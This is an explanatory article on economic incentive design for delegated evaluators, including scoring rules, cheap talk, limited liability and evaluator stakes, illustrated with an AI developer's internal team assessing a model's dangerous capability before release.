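# Getting honest technical assessments from delegated evaluators: incentives, contracts and AI developers' internal teams

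## Why an expert's report may not be honest

In delegated evaluation, someone who has to make a decision relies on another person's technical judgement. For example, a company's board might ask its engineers whether a product is safe to sell. An AI developer might ask some of its own staff whether a new model could help a criminal attack a computer network, and base its release decision partly on their answer. The evaluators know more than the decision-maker, which is why they are asked and also why a bad answer is hard to catch. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly under the headings of principal–agent theory, mechanism design and delegated expertise.

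The principal is the party that relies on the report to make a decision, and the evaluator is the person or team that investigates and reports. A manager, a board, a regulator or the public can each be the principal. One party can also hold both roles, as when a manager receives a test team's report and then reports to the board, which answers to a regulator. A manager who wants to release the product as much as the team does is a poor stand-in for the board or the public, so it matters whose decision the report is meant to inform.

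### The running example

A developer has finished training a model, and an internal team investigates whether the model has a particular dangerous capability. The truth, x, is 1 if the model has the capability and 0 if it does not. After the tests, the team believes that x is 1 with probability p. Nobody outside the team can see p, so the principal sees only the report r, the probability that the team writes down.

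| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | the truth about the dangerous capability | 1 or 0 |
| p | the team's private belief that x = 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| r | the probability the team reports | between 0 and 1 |
| t | the release threshold: the principal holds the model back if r is at least t | 0.2 |
| B | the stake: what the team gains from release, whatever the truth | $100,000 |
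| k | the score size: the sum that multiplies a scoring rule (a payment based on r and x) | $1 million |

A threshold of 0.2 suits a principal for whom releasing a dangerous model is four times as bad as holding back a safe one. At p = 0.2 the two expected losses are equal, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

Without the scoring rule, r affects only the release. A team that believes 0.3 loses $100,000 if it reports 0.3, but if it reports 0.15, the model is released and the team collects the money. A team that believes 0.9 can do the same. Every team does best by reporting a number under 0.2, whatever it found, so a principal who understands this learns nothing from the number. This also hurts teams with good news, because a team that has tested hard and believes 0.02 cannot make its report stand out from the others.

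### Idleness, falsehood and the stake

A report can be bad because the evaluator did too little work. Suppose the team spends an afternoon running a standard set of questions, sees nothing alarming and reports 0.05. The report may be sincere, with r equal to p, and still be worth little because p is based on almost no evidence. The standard name for this problem is moral hazard, which Myerson (2007) describes in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* as the need to give people a reason to make efforts that others cannot easily monitor.

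A report can also be bad because it misstates what the evaluator found. For example, the team does the work and believes p is 0.3, but writes 0.15. Myerson calls the problem of getting people to share private information honestly "adverse selection". It is worst when a finding is "soft", meaning that no third party can verify it. Test transcripts and scores are fairly hard evidence. A judgement that the testers tried the right attacks, or that a failed attempt came close, is soft, and p depends heavily on such judgements.

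A stake in whether a project goes ahead can lead an expert to skip the investigation or misreport what he finds. *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) sets this motive aside by starting with an expert who has no such stake and responds only to money. If he already knew the answer, he would report it truthfully for a flat fee. But investigating takes effort, so under a flat fee he stays ignorant and reports whatever he likes. The paper also proves that pay good enough to make him investigate is good enough to make him report what he finds, because he would have no reason to make the effort if he planned to give the same answer regardless.

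A stake that tempts a team to misreport also removes its reason to work, because a team that intends to report less than 0.2 whatever the tests show has no use for them. Any reward for bad news must then cover both the effort of testing and the $100,000 that the team forgoes by reporting it.

A principal who misunderstands why a report is unreliable will choose the wrong remedy. A larger testing budget doesn't help if the team already knows the answer and slants its report. Abolishing a bonus tied to release removes that motive to slant the report, but a bored team on a fixed salary still won't investigate thoroughly.

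### What survives when there is no contract

In the running example, the conflict is total because the team's gain does not depend on x. Most real evaluators care at least somewhat about getting the answer right. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such an evaluator reveals when the choice of words has no direct effect on the evaluator's payoff, nobody can verify what is said, and the principal has promised nothing. Economists call this cheap talk.

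The version usually used for calculation has a state s that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here, s is how widely the developer could safely release the model, from not at all to everyone. The evaluator knows s. The principal hears a message, chooses the actual extent of release, a, and suffers a loss of (a − s)². The evaluator's loss is (a − s − b)², so at every state the evaluator wants a release that is wider by b than the principal wants. (This b is a difference in taste, not the money stake B.) In this example, b is 0.05.

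Exact, honest reporting is unstable. If the principal believed every number, an evaluator who saw 0.50 would report 0.55. If the principal then subtracted 0.05 from every report, the evaluator would add 0.10. Every exact reporting rule gives the evaluator a reason to exaggerate further, but a rule can be stable if the evaluator reveals only which of a few intervals contains s and the principal responds with the middle of that interval.

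An evaluator whose s is exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so the release it wants, s + b, must lie halfway between the two releases those messages lead to. This implies that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 and cut points near 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth does not fit, because the increases in length alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The evaluator can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages, and the principal responds to them with releases of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

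The principal's expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, a formula that Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, use in the same setting. It comes to 0.0159. With no information at all the principal would choose 0.5 every time and lose 0.0833 on average. The same arithmetic for other values of b shows how quickly talk degrades:

| Evaluator's bias b | Most messages that can survive | Principal's expected loss |
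|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.0833 |

Crawford and Sobel prove this more generally. Under fairly broad assumptions, the closer the two parties' preferences are, the more the best equilibrium reveals. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2019) corrects errors in the proof that such interval equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

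The message in favour of wide release is the vaguest. The evaluator says "release it widely" in more than half of all possible states, and "hardly release it at all" in about an eighth of them. An admission against the evaluator's own interest is therefore more informative than a recommendation in line with it.

The evaluator gains nothing from its slant either. The principal corrects for it, so the average release is no wider than it would be under full honesty, and the imprecision of the messages hurts the evaluator too. Its expected loss is 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the exact truth. Both sides would agree to honest reporting if either could make it credible.

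These figures describe the best case. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, stress that the game always has worse equilibria too, including a "babbling" equilibrium in which the evaluator's report carries no information and the principal rationally ignores it. They also list uses of the model outside the laboratory, such as explaining why credit ratings come in a few coarse grades.

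People in experiments are somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders consistently revealed more than the most informative equilibrium permits, and receivers relied on them more, although average payoffs were very close to those of that equilibrium. Some people evidently dislike lying or do not work out how far to exaggerate. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak support for a release decision, because the stakes in a laboratory are small and a professional evaluator has time to work out how far to exaggerate.

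### What a contract adds

A contract here means a promise, made before the expert reports, about what will follow from the report. The promise can concern money or the decision itself. For example, a principal can limit in advance which decisions a report can lead to.

Krishna and Morgan add payments to Crawford and Sobel's game. The principal commits to a payment of zero or more for each possible report, but stays free to choose the action afterwards. This makes full honesty possible. In the example, the cheapest schedule that achieves it pays 2b(1 − s), which falls linearly from 0.10 for the worst news to zero for the best. This slope exactly offsets the evaluator's incentive to inflate the report slightly.

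The schedule also costs the principal more than it saves, since the payments average b, or 0.05, and prevent a loss of only 0.0159. Krishna and Morgan show that buying complete honesty is never the best contract in their model. The best contract pays for precise reports only at the bottom of the scale, here for s below about 0.23, and leaves the other reports vague and unpaid. By their formulas, the principal's loss and payments then total about 0.0125, roughly a fifth less than with no contract.

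That pessimism does not automatically apply to dangerous technology, because the comparison assumes that a given error harms the principal and the evaluator equally. If errors harm the principal a little over three times as much as the evaluator, the full-honesty schedule is better than no contract. The harm from a dangerous model could exceed an engineer's private concern by a much larger factor.

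The running example has a bigger obstacle. Krishna and Morgan's evaluator cares how well the action fits the state, so a payment that depends only on the report can get it to report different states differently. The team with the $100,000 stake doesn't care about the fit. Any sum the principal attaches to r = 0.3 is worth as much to a team that believes 0.02 as to one that believes 0.3, so the team will report whichever number pays best, whatever it believes. The payment has to depend on something correlated with the truth, ideally x itself. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that if the contract can refer to the true state, the principal can get the expert to carry out any feasible investigation and report it honestly, even though the principal can't observe the work or the findings. If the principal has no source of information except the expert, the paper calls the situation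 "hopeless".

How much the principal must pay the expert depends on limited liability, a limit on what the expert can be made to pay. Gromb and Martimort note that without it, the principal could simply make the expert bear the project's gains and losses. No team of engineers could cover the losses from a serious accident, so the principal has to rely mainly on rewards and ends up paying the team more than enough to compensate for its effort.

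### The revelation principle and the need to keep promises

A principal could offer endlessly many contracts, and under many of them evaluators would distort their reports in complicated ways. The revelation principle lets the principal consider only contracts under which honesty is the evaluator's best choice, because these can achieve any outcome that other contracts can.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose that under some mixture of pay and release rules, every team finds it best to report 0.05 less than it believes. A team with p = 0.22 reports 0.17, and the principal releases the model. Now suppose the principal asks teams for their true beliefs and promises to subtract the 0.05 itself, then pay and decide exactly as before. If the team still reported 0.17, it would get the outcome that a report of 0.12 would have brought under the old scheme. It could have reported 0.12 then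 but preferred 0.17, so it now reports its true belief. Myerson describes the general case in terms of a trustworthy mediator who collects everyone's private information and makes any false reports on their behalf.

Under the revelation principle, a designer loses nothing by considering only schemes that reward the truth, which reduces an otherwise hopeless search to a manageable calculation. The principle does not make honesty free or improve any decision, and the model is still released. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and credits Myerson with the most general one, which covers hidden effort as well as hidden information. It also notes a limit: a scheme may have one equilibrium in which everybody is honest and others, with worse results, in which they are not.

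The new scheme works only if the principal keeps its promise. It has promised to release the model after an honest report of 0.22, but its own threshold is 0.2, so it would rather hold the model back. If it does, the team loses $100,000 for telling the truth, and the next team will go back to shading its report. Krishna and Morgan make the general point that a principal who is not bound will use an honest report to its own advantage, and an evaluator who foresees this will hold something back. The revelation principle's guarantee of honesty therefore fails, in general, when the principal cannot commit.

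Principals differ a lot in what they can commit to. A manager can sign a bonus agreement but rarely gives up the release decision by contract, and a board can overrule the manager anyway. A regulator can publish a rule in advance and be taken to court if it breaks the rule. The public can't sign anything, so it relies on legislators to make promises for it and on later legislators to keep them. Promises of payment that depend on x are also fragile, because the principal may owe a team its largest reward for correct bad news just when the principal is least inclined to pay.

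## Paying for accuracy and for the work behind it

Suppose the principal keeps its promises, everyone eventually learns whether the model has the dangerous capability, and the team gains nothing from a release. The last two assumptions are generous, but they let us see what paying for accuracy can achieve on its own.

A scoring rule sets the team's pay from r and x. It is proper if the team can never expect to earn more than it would by reporting exactly what it believes, and strictly proper if the team would expect to earn less from any other report.

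The most obvious formula, which deducts from $1 million in proportion to the gap between r and x, is not proper. It pays the team k(1 − |x − r|), where k is $1 million. A team that believes 0.3 expects $580,000 if it reports 0.3, but $700,000 if it reports 0, because it expects to be exactly right seven times out of ten. Under this rule, a team does best by reporting 0 if its belief is below 0.5 and 1 if its belief is above 0.5.

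### The quadratic rule

Squaring the gap fixes the problem. The team now gets k(1 − (x − r)²). To see why this rule is proper, write the gap as (x − p) + (p − r) and square it:

(x − r)² = (x − p)² + 2(x − p)(p − r) + (p − r)²

On average the team expects x to equal p, so the middle term averages zero. The first term averages p(1 − p) whatever the team reports. This leaves:

expected pay = k(1 − p(1 − p)) − k(p − r)²

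The report appears only in the last term, so a misreport costs the team k(p − r)² in expectation and honesty costs it nothing. For a team that believes 0.3, with k at $1 million, the figures are:

| Report | Pay if x = 1 | Pay if x = 0 | Expected pay | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $510,000 | $910,000 | $790,000 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $437,500 | $937,500 | $787,500 | $2,500 |
| 0.15 | $277,500 | $977,500 | $767,500 | $22,500 |
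| 0.00 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $90,000 |

The penalty is very small when a team's report is close to what it believes. A team that believes 0.21 and reports 0.19, just under the release threshold, gives up only $400. A team with no stake in the release still has no reason to misreport, but $400 would not deter a team that gains from release.

### Where proper rules come from

Infinitely many scoring rules are proper, and Leonard Savage described the structure they all share in 1971. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) restates his result that a rule is proper exactly when its payments come from the tangents of a convex function, which is a curve that never dips below any of its tangents.

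Let G(p) be the expected pay of an honest team with belief p. For a fixed report r, the expected pay is p times the pay if x = 1, plus (1 − p) times the pay if x = 0, which is a straight line in p. If honesty is always best, this line touches G at r and lies on or below it everywhere else. Every point of G therefore has a straight line that touches it from below, so G is convex.

The argument also works in reverse, so any convex curve G can be used to make a rule. The team's payment is the height of the tangent at r, measured at x = 1 if the model is dangerous and at x = 0 if it is safe, which is G(r) + G′(r)(x − r). A misreport costs the team the vertical distance between the curve and the tangent at the false report. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing it can serve as the tangent. According to Liu and Saona's *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for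 Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Gneiting and Raftery later extended the result from a finite list of outcomes to general ones.

For the quadratic rule, G is the parabola k(1 − p(1 − p)), which bends equally everywhere, so the cost of a misreport depends only on its size. The other standard choice is the logarithmic rule, which pays k ln r if x = 1 and k ln(1 − r) if x = 0. Its curve, k(p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)), bends more sharply towards 0 and 1, so misreporting a small probability costs much more than under the quadratic rule. The next table compares the two, with a score size of $1 million for the quadratic rule and $500,000 for the logarithmic one, so that their curves bend equally at 0.5.

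| Belief | Report | Cost under the quadratic rule | Cost under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | $22,500 | $23,600 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | $22,500 | $36,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | $361 | $20,500 |

The quadratic rule gives the team almost no reason to distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk, even if the principal cares about the difference. The logarithmic rule does give it a reason, but through enormous fines. A team that reports 0.001 on a model that proves dangerous owes about $3.5 million, and a team that reports 0 owes an infinite amount. Papireddygari and Waggoner exclude infinite fines from their analysis because no contract with limited liability could contain one. A principal could forbid reports below 0.001 and add $3.5 million to every payment so that the team never owes money. But then a team that honestly reports 0.02 would collect about $3.4 million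 on average, nearly all of it regardless of the report's quality.

### Paying for the investigation

The discussion so far assumes the team has already formed its belief. Now suppose the team and the principal both start with a belief of 0.16, and the team can run a set of tests that costs it $50,000 in effort. The tests are equally likely to lower the belief to 0.02 or raise it to 0.3.

Under the quadratic rule with k at $1 million, a team that does not test reports 0.16 and expects to be paid $865,600. A team that tests expects $980,400 if the result is 0.02 and $790,000 if it is 0.3, for an average of $885,200. Testing raises expected pay by $19,600 but costs $50,000, so the team skips the tests and honestly reports 0.16.

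Under any proper rule, the evaluator's expected gain from investigating, before costs, is the average of G over the beliefs the investigation could produce, minus G at the starting belief. For the quadratic rule, this equals k times the variance of the final belief, or k × 0.14² here. Any positive k makes honest reporting the evaluator's best choice, but running these tests is worthwhile for the evaluator only if k is above about $2.55 million.

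The tests may be worth far more to the principal than they cost. Suppose the principal loses $40 million if it releases a dangerous model and $10 million if it holds back a safe one, which fits its threshold of 0.2. Without tests, it releases the model and expects to lose 0.16 × $40 million, or $6.4 million. With tests, it releases the model if the probability of danger is 0.02 and holds it back if the probability is 0.3, and it expects to lose $3.9 million. If an honest team skips the tests because it doesn't find $50,000 of effort worthwhile, the principal misses out on an expected benefit of $2.5 million.

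Refusing to pay for a report of 0.16, which shows that the team hasn't done any tests, helps only a little. The team can still skip the tests and report 0.02 as if it had run them. Under the same quadratic rule, this earns it $846,000 on average, which is $39,200 less than the $885,200 it would earn by testing. That difference is double what it was, but it is still less than the $50,000 cost of testing, so the team invents a result. This is worse than an honest guess because the principal may mistake the invented result for evidence.

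A contract therefore has to make working and reporting honestly pay better than three alternatives: working and then lying, not working and reporting an honest guess, and not working and lying. Proper rules simplify this problem because a team that hasn't worked does best by reporting its honest guess.

### Limited liability and the kinked rule

Raising the size of the quadratic score to $2.55 million would lead the team to run the tests, but the team would then receive about $2.26 million on average for $50,000 of work. It would receive most of that sum even without testing. A better rule pays as little as possible for a guess and as much as possible for a change of belief in either direction.

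Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu found the rule that gives the strongest reason to investigate a yes-or-no question when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. Liu and Saona set out its formula. For a starting belief of 0.16 and a maximum of $600,000, it works as follows:

| Report | Pay if the model is dangerous | Pay if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 or more | $600,000 | $0 |
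| Less than 0.16 | $0 | $114,286 |

The team is in effect betting on whether the risk is higher or lower than everyone thought. The prize for "higher" is larger because that bet is less likely to win. A team that runs no tests expects $96,000 from either bet. A team that runs them expects $180,000 after a result of 0.3 and $112,000 after a result of 0.02, which averages $146,000. Testing therefore raises the team's expected payment by $50,000, exactly what the tests cost.

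The curve G behind this rule consists of two straight lines that meet in a kink at 0.16. A cap on payments limits the curve's total bend. The quadratic rule spreads its bend evenly from 0 to 1, so much of it lies at beliefs that the tests will never produce. The kinked rule puts the whole bend at the starting belief, where it rewards movement in either direction. With a cap of $1 million, the reward for running these tests is $19,600 under the quadratic rule and $83,333 under the kinked rule. The best rule also depends only on the starting belief, so the principal can choose it without knowing how informative the tests are.

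The team still receives $146,000 for tests that cost $50,000. It could get the $96,000 surplus by guessing, and the principal can't remove that surplus without making the team pay for wrong guesses. If the team could pay, the principal could charge it $96,000 in advance. If payments must be zero or more, no contract would be cheaper for these tests. Papireddygari and Waggoner look for the lowest expected payment under limited liability and likewise arrive at a curve with a single point, including for questions with more than two answers.

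The kinked rule has a serious weakness for release decisions because it is proper but not strictly proper. All reports on the same side of 0.16 pay the same, so a team that believes the probability is 0.3 loses nothing by reporting 0.18, which is under the release threshold. The principal can break such ties by mixing in a strictly proper rule. If nine-tenths of a $1 million maximum follows the kinked rule and one-tenth follows the quadratic rule, every misreport lowers the team's expected pay, and the reward for running the tests is still about $77,000.

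### When the team decides how hard to look

Teams can usually choose how much to investigate and what to focus on. Testers can try 20 attacks or 200, and they can concentrate on finding danger or on ruling it out. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the expert can choose any set of possible final beliefs, with any probabilities, as long as the beliefs average out to the starting belief. More informative choices cost more.

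This freedom makes the kinked contract above inadequate. Suppose the cost of an investigation grows with the square of how far it moves the belief, so that a move of 0.14 in either direction costs $50,000 and a move of 0.07 costs $12,500. The contract's reward grows only in proportion to the distance, so the smaller move earns the team $25,000. After costs, the team is $12,500 better off with the smaller move than with either guessing or running the full tests. It will therefore stop halfway, with a belief of 0.09 or 0.23, and report that belief honestly.

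To get the full investigation, the principal must double both prizes, to $1.2 million and about $229,000. The team then does best by stopping at exactly 0.02 or 0.3, but its average pay rises to $292,000 and its surplus to $242,000. A quadratic rule would do badly here because its reward, like the cost, grows with the square of the distance. The team would do nothing if k were below $2.55 million and would pursue complete certainty if k were above it.

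In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the principal can write a contract to induce any feasible investigation, and the investigation it wants determines how much the payments for different reports must differ. They also show when the principal pays no more than it would if it could watch the work. This holds, for example, if the expert is risk-neutral and can face large enough penalties, even if the expert may quit after seeing the results. Under limited liability, for a yes-or-no question, the principal avoids overpaying only if it doesn't ask for too much learning relative to the cost of that learning and to what the expert could earn elsewhere.

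If the members of a salaried team could earn $242,000 elsewhere in the same period, the principal has to pay them that much anyway. It can eliminate the surplus by turning part of their salaries into prizes for accuracy, but their income then depends on how one prediction turns out.

### Menus, decisions and the best contract's honesty

A scoring rule can also be read as a menu with a different pair of payments for each report. A team reveals its belief by choosing the pair it likes best. *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem* by Zermeño Vallés (2012) compares such menus with contracts that offer the expert only one payment scheme, under which pay can still depend on the decision and its outcome. The single scheme is always worse in his model, where the expert has no personal stake in the decision.

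He gives the example of a gambler who hires an expert on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. The best menu lets the expert choose between being paid only if the Celtics win and being paid only if the Lakers win. The expert can then typically tell the gambler to bet on one team while staking his own pay on the other. This makes sense because a bet on an unlikely winner can be good if the odds are generous enough.

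The same thing happens in the running example to a team that puts the probability of danger at 0.18. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the principal releases the model, but above the starting belief of 0.16, so the team is paid only if the released model proves dangerous. A board would find that hard to defend in public. But the menu lets the principal reward learning without changing its decision. With a single scheme, it almost always has to distort its decisions to motivate the expert. Some distortion can remain even with menus if one decision, such as holding the model back, would keep the truth from being discovered and so force the principal to pay a flat amount.

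The principal might also wonder whether honesty is worth paying for. *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025) studies an expert who either discovers the true state or learns nothing, with more effort making discovery more likely. The expert then names a state without giving a probability. If the principal eventually observes the truth, it can do as well with a contract that pays only for a correct report as with any other contract. Under that contract, an expert who finds the truth reports it.

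The cheapest contract that gets an expert to do the work may not also secure an honest report if the principal sees only a noisy consequence of its decision, such as the value of an investment portfolio. Shao and Fang construct a case with four states in which finding the truth costs the expert 1. The cheapest contract that secures both work and honesty costs 5/3 on average. Another contract costs only about 1.59, but it leads the expert to report the second state when the first is true. The principal accepts this misreport because, when the first state is true, it does equally well whether the expert reports the first or the second.

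They also prove that the best contract induces honest reporting if a truthful report is worth sufficiently more to the principal than any false one. This is reassuring for a release decision that depends on the report, but less so for findings that don't affect the present decision. A principal who wants to save money has no reason to pay for those findings to be accurate, even though a regulator or another developer might need them later.

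### What the principal needs to know about costs

The $600,000 contract was right for a single set of tests that cost $50,000. If the tests cost $60,000, the team will guess, and the principal will pay an average of $96,000 for information it already had. If they cost $20,000, the team will run them and keep a surplus of $126,000. Clemen (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, concluded that a decision-maker needs substantial knowledge of an expert's costs to design the right contract. He also drew some arguments for employing experts in-house from his analysis. A manager probably knows more about an internal team's costs, but that team is also more likely to have a stake in the answer.

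Kent Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989) focuses on the difficulty that the principal does not know these costs, for a forecaster who can buy extra precision at a constant price per unit. A simple response is to fix the largest payment the principal can afford and choose the rule that keeps the expert willing to work up to the highest possible cost. Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu designed the kinked rule for this purpose. With a maximum payment of $1 million, the expert will do the tests at any cost up to $83,333, and the principal does not need to know the actual cost.

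If several experts could do the job, the principal can make them compete. Braverman and Oshri (2018), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, propose auctioning a contract that pays the expert whatever the information turns out to be worth to the principal, minus a fixed sum. The experts bid on that sum. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the contract is worth to them.

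Suppose two outside firms can run the tests, one for $50,000 and the other for $300,000. The tests are worth $2.5 million to the principal, and each firm bids that value minus its own cost, so the bids are $2.45 million and $2.2 million. The cheaper firm wins, pays the other firm's bid of $2.2 million and makes an expected profit of $250,000. The principal gains $2.2 million, the same as if it had employed the more expensive firm directly and watched it work.

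Limited liability is again the difficulty, because the winner takes over the consequences of the decision and owes the principal $35.8 million if it reports 0.02 on a model that proves dangerous. The auction also needs at least two experts with access to the model, which a developer with one internal team does not have.

The principal can also learn the right contract from experience. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal who deals with the same expert over many rounds, without knowing at the start what each level of effort costs or how informative it is. The paper's algorithm estimates how profitable each level could be, with more optimistic estimates for levels the principal has rarely tried. It then offers a scoring rule designed to induce the most promising level, and adjusts the payments slightly to make sure the expert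 chooses that level.

After T rounds, the principal's total shortfall compared with the best contract grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks with the cube root of T, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. This is slow for a company that makes a few major releases a year. The method also assumes that the principal sees which level of effort the expert chose, which removes much of the original problem. It further assumes that the principal learns the truth after every round and that the expert never slacks now to get better terms later.

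### Risk aversion

These calculations all assume that the team cares only about its average pay. Most people would accept lower average pay to avoid a gamble, and a scoring rule is a gamble. Under the quadratic rule, a team that believes the probability is 0.3 and reports 0.3 gets either $510,000 or $910,000, with an average of $790,000. If it reports 0.5, it gets $750,000 for certain. A sufficiently cautious team will prefer the certain sum, and Liu and Saona use a similar example to show that the quadratic rule is not proper for such people. Cautious teams generally tend to shade their reports towards 0.5.

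They describe risk aversion with a single number, θ, and the utility function −e^(−θz), where z is money. Take θ = 2, with money in millions of dollars. A team like this would accept about $283,000 in place of an even chance of $1 million. The quadratic rule with k at $1 million leads it to make these reports:

| Belief | Report that the team prefers |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 |
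| 0.70 | 0.60 |

The team that believes 0.10 reports a number above the release threshold, so the principal holds back a model it would have released had it known the team's belief. When the threshold is low, this distortion causes false alarms. It makes a fairly reassuring finding look alarming, and the principal can correct for this only if it knows how cautious the team is.

If the principal does know θ, it can design the payments so that honesty maximizes the team's expected utility rather than its expected money. Liu and Saona start from an ordinary proper score s between 0 and 1 and pay −(1/θ) ln(1 − s(1 − e^(−θ))). This payment rises faster at higher scores because an extra dollar is worth less to a team that already has many.

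They then look for the payment rule that gives a risk-averse expert the strongest reason to investigate when payments must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. The best rule is again a curve with a kink at the starting belief, and it depends only on that belief and on θ. For the team above, with a starting belief of 0.16 and a maximum of $1 million, a low report pays $1 million if the model is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. A high report pays $1 million if the model is dangerous and about $602,000 if it is safe.

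This rule makes the tests worthwhile at any cost up to about $153,000. If the principal instead adapts the earlier kinked rule to the team's risk aversion, the limit is about $44,000. The earlier rule usually pays little but offers a prize for spotting danger, whereas the new one usually pays well but pays nothing after a false reassurance. A cautious team will work harder to avoid a rare loss than to win a rare prize. The new rule is also more expensive for the principal, paying the team about $851,000 on average, compared with $194,000 under the adapted rule. Liu and Saona maximize the incentive to work, subject to a cap, and do not try to minimize the cost.

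Some risk aversion can strengthen an expert's motive to investigate, but extreme risk aversion destroys it. In Liu and Saona's example, with even odds at the start and a maximum payment of 1, the highest cost at which the expert will work is 0.25 without risk aversion and 0.263 with a moderate amount, and it falls towards zero as the aversion grows further. Whitmeyer and Zhang add that the principal must pay a risk-averse expert more for information than if it could watch the work. The expert has to bear some risk to have a reason to learn, and wants compensation for it.

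Liu and Saona show that rules that work for everyone, which a principal could use without knowing θ, can do very little. Apart from some freedom in how they treat reports of complete certainty, they either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome that the expert called more likely occurs, and a smaller one if it doesn't. The second kind of rule reveals only whether the expert's belief is above or below 0.5, so a principal whose threshold is 0.2 can't tell which side of it a belief below 0.5 falls on.

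The principal can avoid this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money, as Liu and Saona note with reference to work by Nicolas Lambert. The team could get a ticket that wins $1 million with probability 1 − (x − r)². However cautious the members are, they prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one, and the proof for the quadratic rule shows that honesty gives them the highest chance. A team that believes 0.3 has a 79 percent chance of winning if it reports 0.3 and a 75 percent chance if it reports 0.5. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui tested a rule of this kind in experiments and, according to Braverman and Oshri, obtained better probabilities than with the quadratic rule. But the lottery gives the team little reason to work harder. Running the tests would take $50,000 of effort and raise its chance of winning only from 86.6 to 88.5 percent.

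## When the evaluator gains from a favourable answer

A stake in the release can defeat a scoring rule that would otherwise keep a team honest. Suppose the team again gains $100,000 if the principal releases the model, and everyone still learns the truth eventually. Under the quadratic rule, a misreport costs the team k(p − r)² on average. The cheapest lie that gets the model released is a report just under the threshold t. A team whose belief is at or above t will therefore tell that lie whenever

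k(p − t)² < B

When k is $1 million, this holds for every belief from 0.2 to about 0.516. The last column below uses the earlier assumption that the principal loses $40 million by releasing a dangerous model and $10 million by holding back a safe one.

| Belief | Cost to the team of reporting just under 0.2 | What the team reports | Principal's expected loss from the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
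| 0.15 | no need to lie | 0.15 | none |
| 0.21 | $100 | just under 0.2 | $0.5 million |
| 0.30 | $10,000 | just under 0.2 | $5 million |
| 0.50 | $90,000 | just under 0.2 | $15 million |
| 0.60 | $160,000 | 0.60 | none |

The misreporting band is √(B/k) wide, so halving it requires quadrupling k. To narrow it to 0.05, the principal needs a k of 400B, or $40 million. A team that honestly reports 0.02, meaning that the model is probably safe, would then collect about $39 million on average.

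A principal who knows B can use a smaller k if it only wants to make the right decision. With k at $10 million, the band is 0.1 wide, and the principal can announce a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Teams with beliefs between 0.1 and 0.2 then report just under 0.1, and the principal releases their models, as it would if it knew their true beliefs. Teams above 0.2 find the lie too expensive. The principal therefore makes the right decision in every case, even though many of the reports are false.

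The quadratic rule also spends most of its money on errors that don't affect the principal's decision. Boutilier (2011) points out in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that misreports harm the principal only when they change its decision. The payments therefore need to punish errors heavily only near the threshold. The kinked rule can do this if the principal moves the kink to 0.2. A report of 0.2 or more then pays M if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. A lower report pays M/4 if the model is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. A false report just under the threshold now costs the team 1.25M(p − 0.2), which grows in proportion to the distance between p and the threshold rather than the square of that distance. A band of 0.05 requires an M of only $1.6 million.

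No proper scoring rule that ignores the stake can eliminate the band. An honest team's expected pay under the rule changes smoothly as its belief crosses the threshold, but it loses the whole stake at that point. A team whose belief is barely above 0.2 therefore loses almost no expected pay by reporting slightly less, so any stake is enough to tempt it to do so.

The stake also weakens the team's motive to investigate. The tests in the earlier example move the team's belief from 0.16 to either 0.02 or 0.3, and under the $1.6 million kinked rule they raise its average pay by $100,000. But half the time the team must honestly report 0.3 and loses its release, which reduces the average gain by $50,000. The remaining $50,000 only just covers the team's $50,000 of effort.

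### Removing the stake

The most direct remedy is to stop evaluators from gaining when the model is released. A developer can refuse to pay them release bonuses and bar them from owning its shares. Replacing a release bonus with salary costs the developer little, but an engineer who gives up shares in a fast-growing company will want something in return.

A partial ban reduces the band proportionally less than the stake, because the band's width depends on the square root of the stake. If the developer removes 90 percent of the $100,000, the remaining $10,000 still leaves a band of 0.1 under the quadratic rule with k at $1 million, which is only about two-thirds narrower than before.

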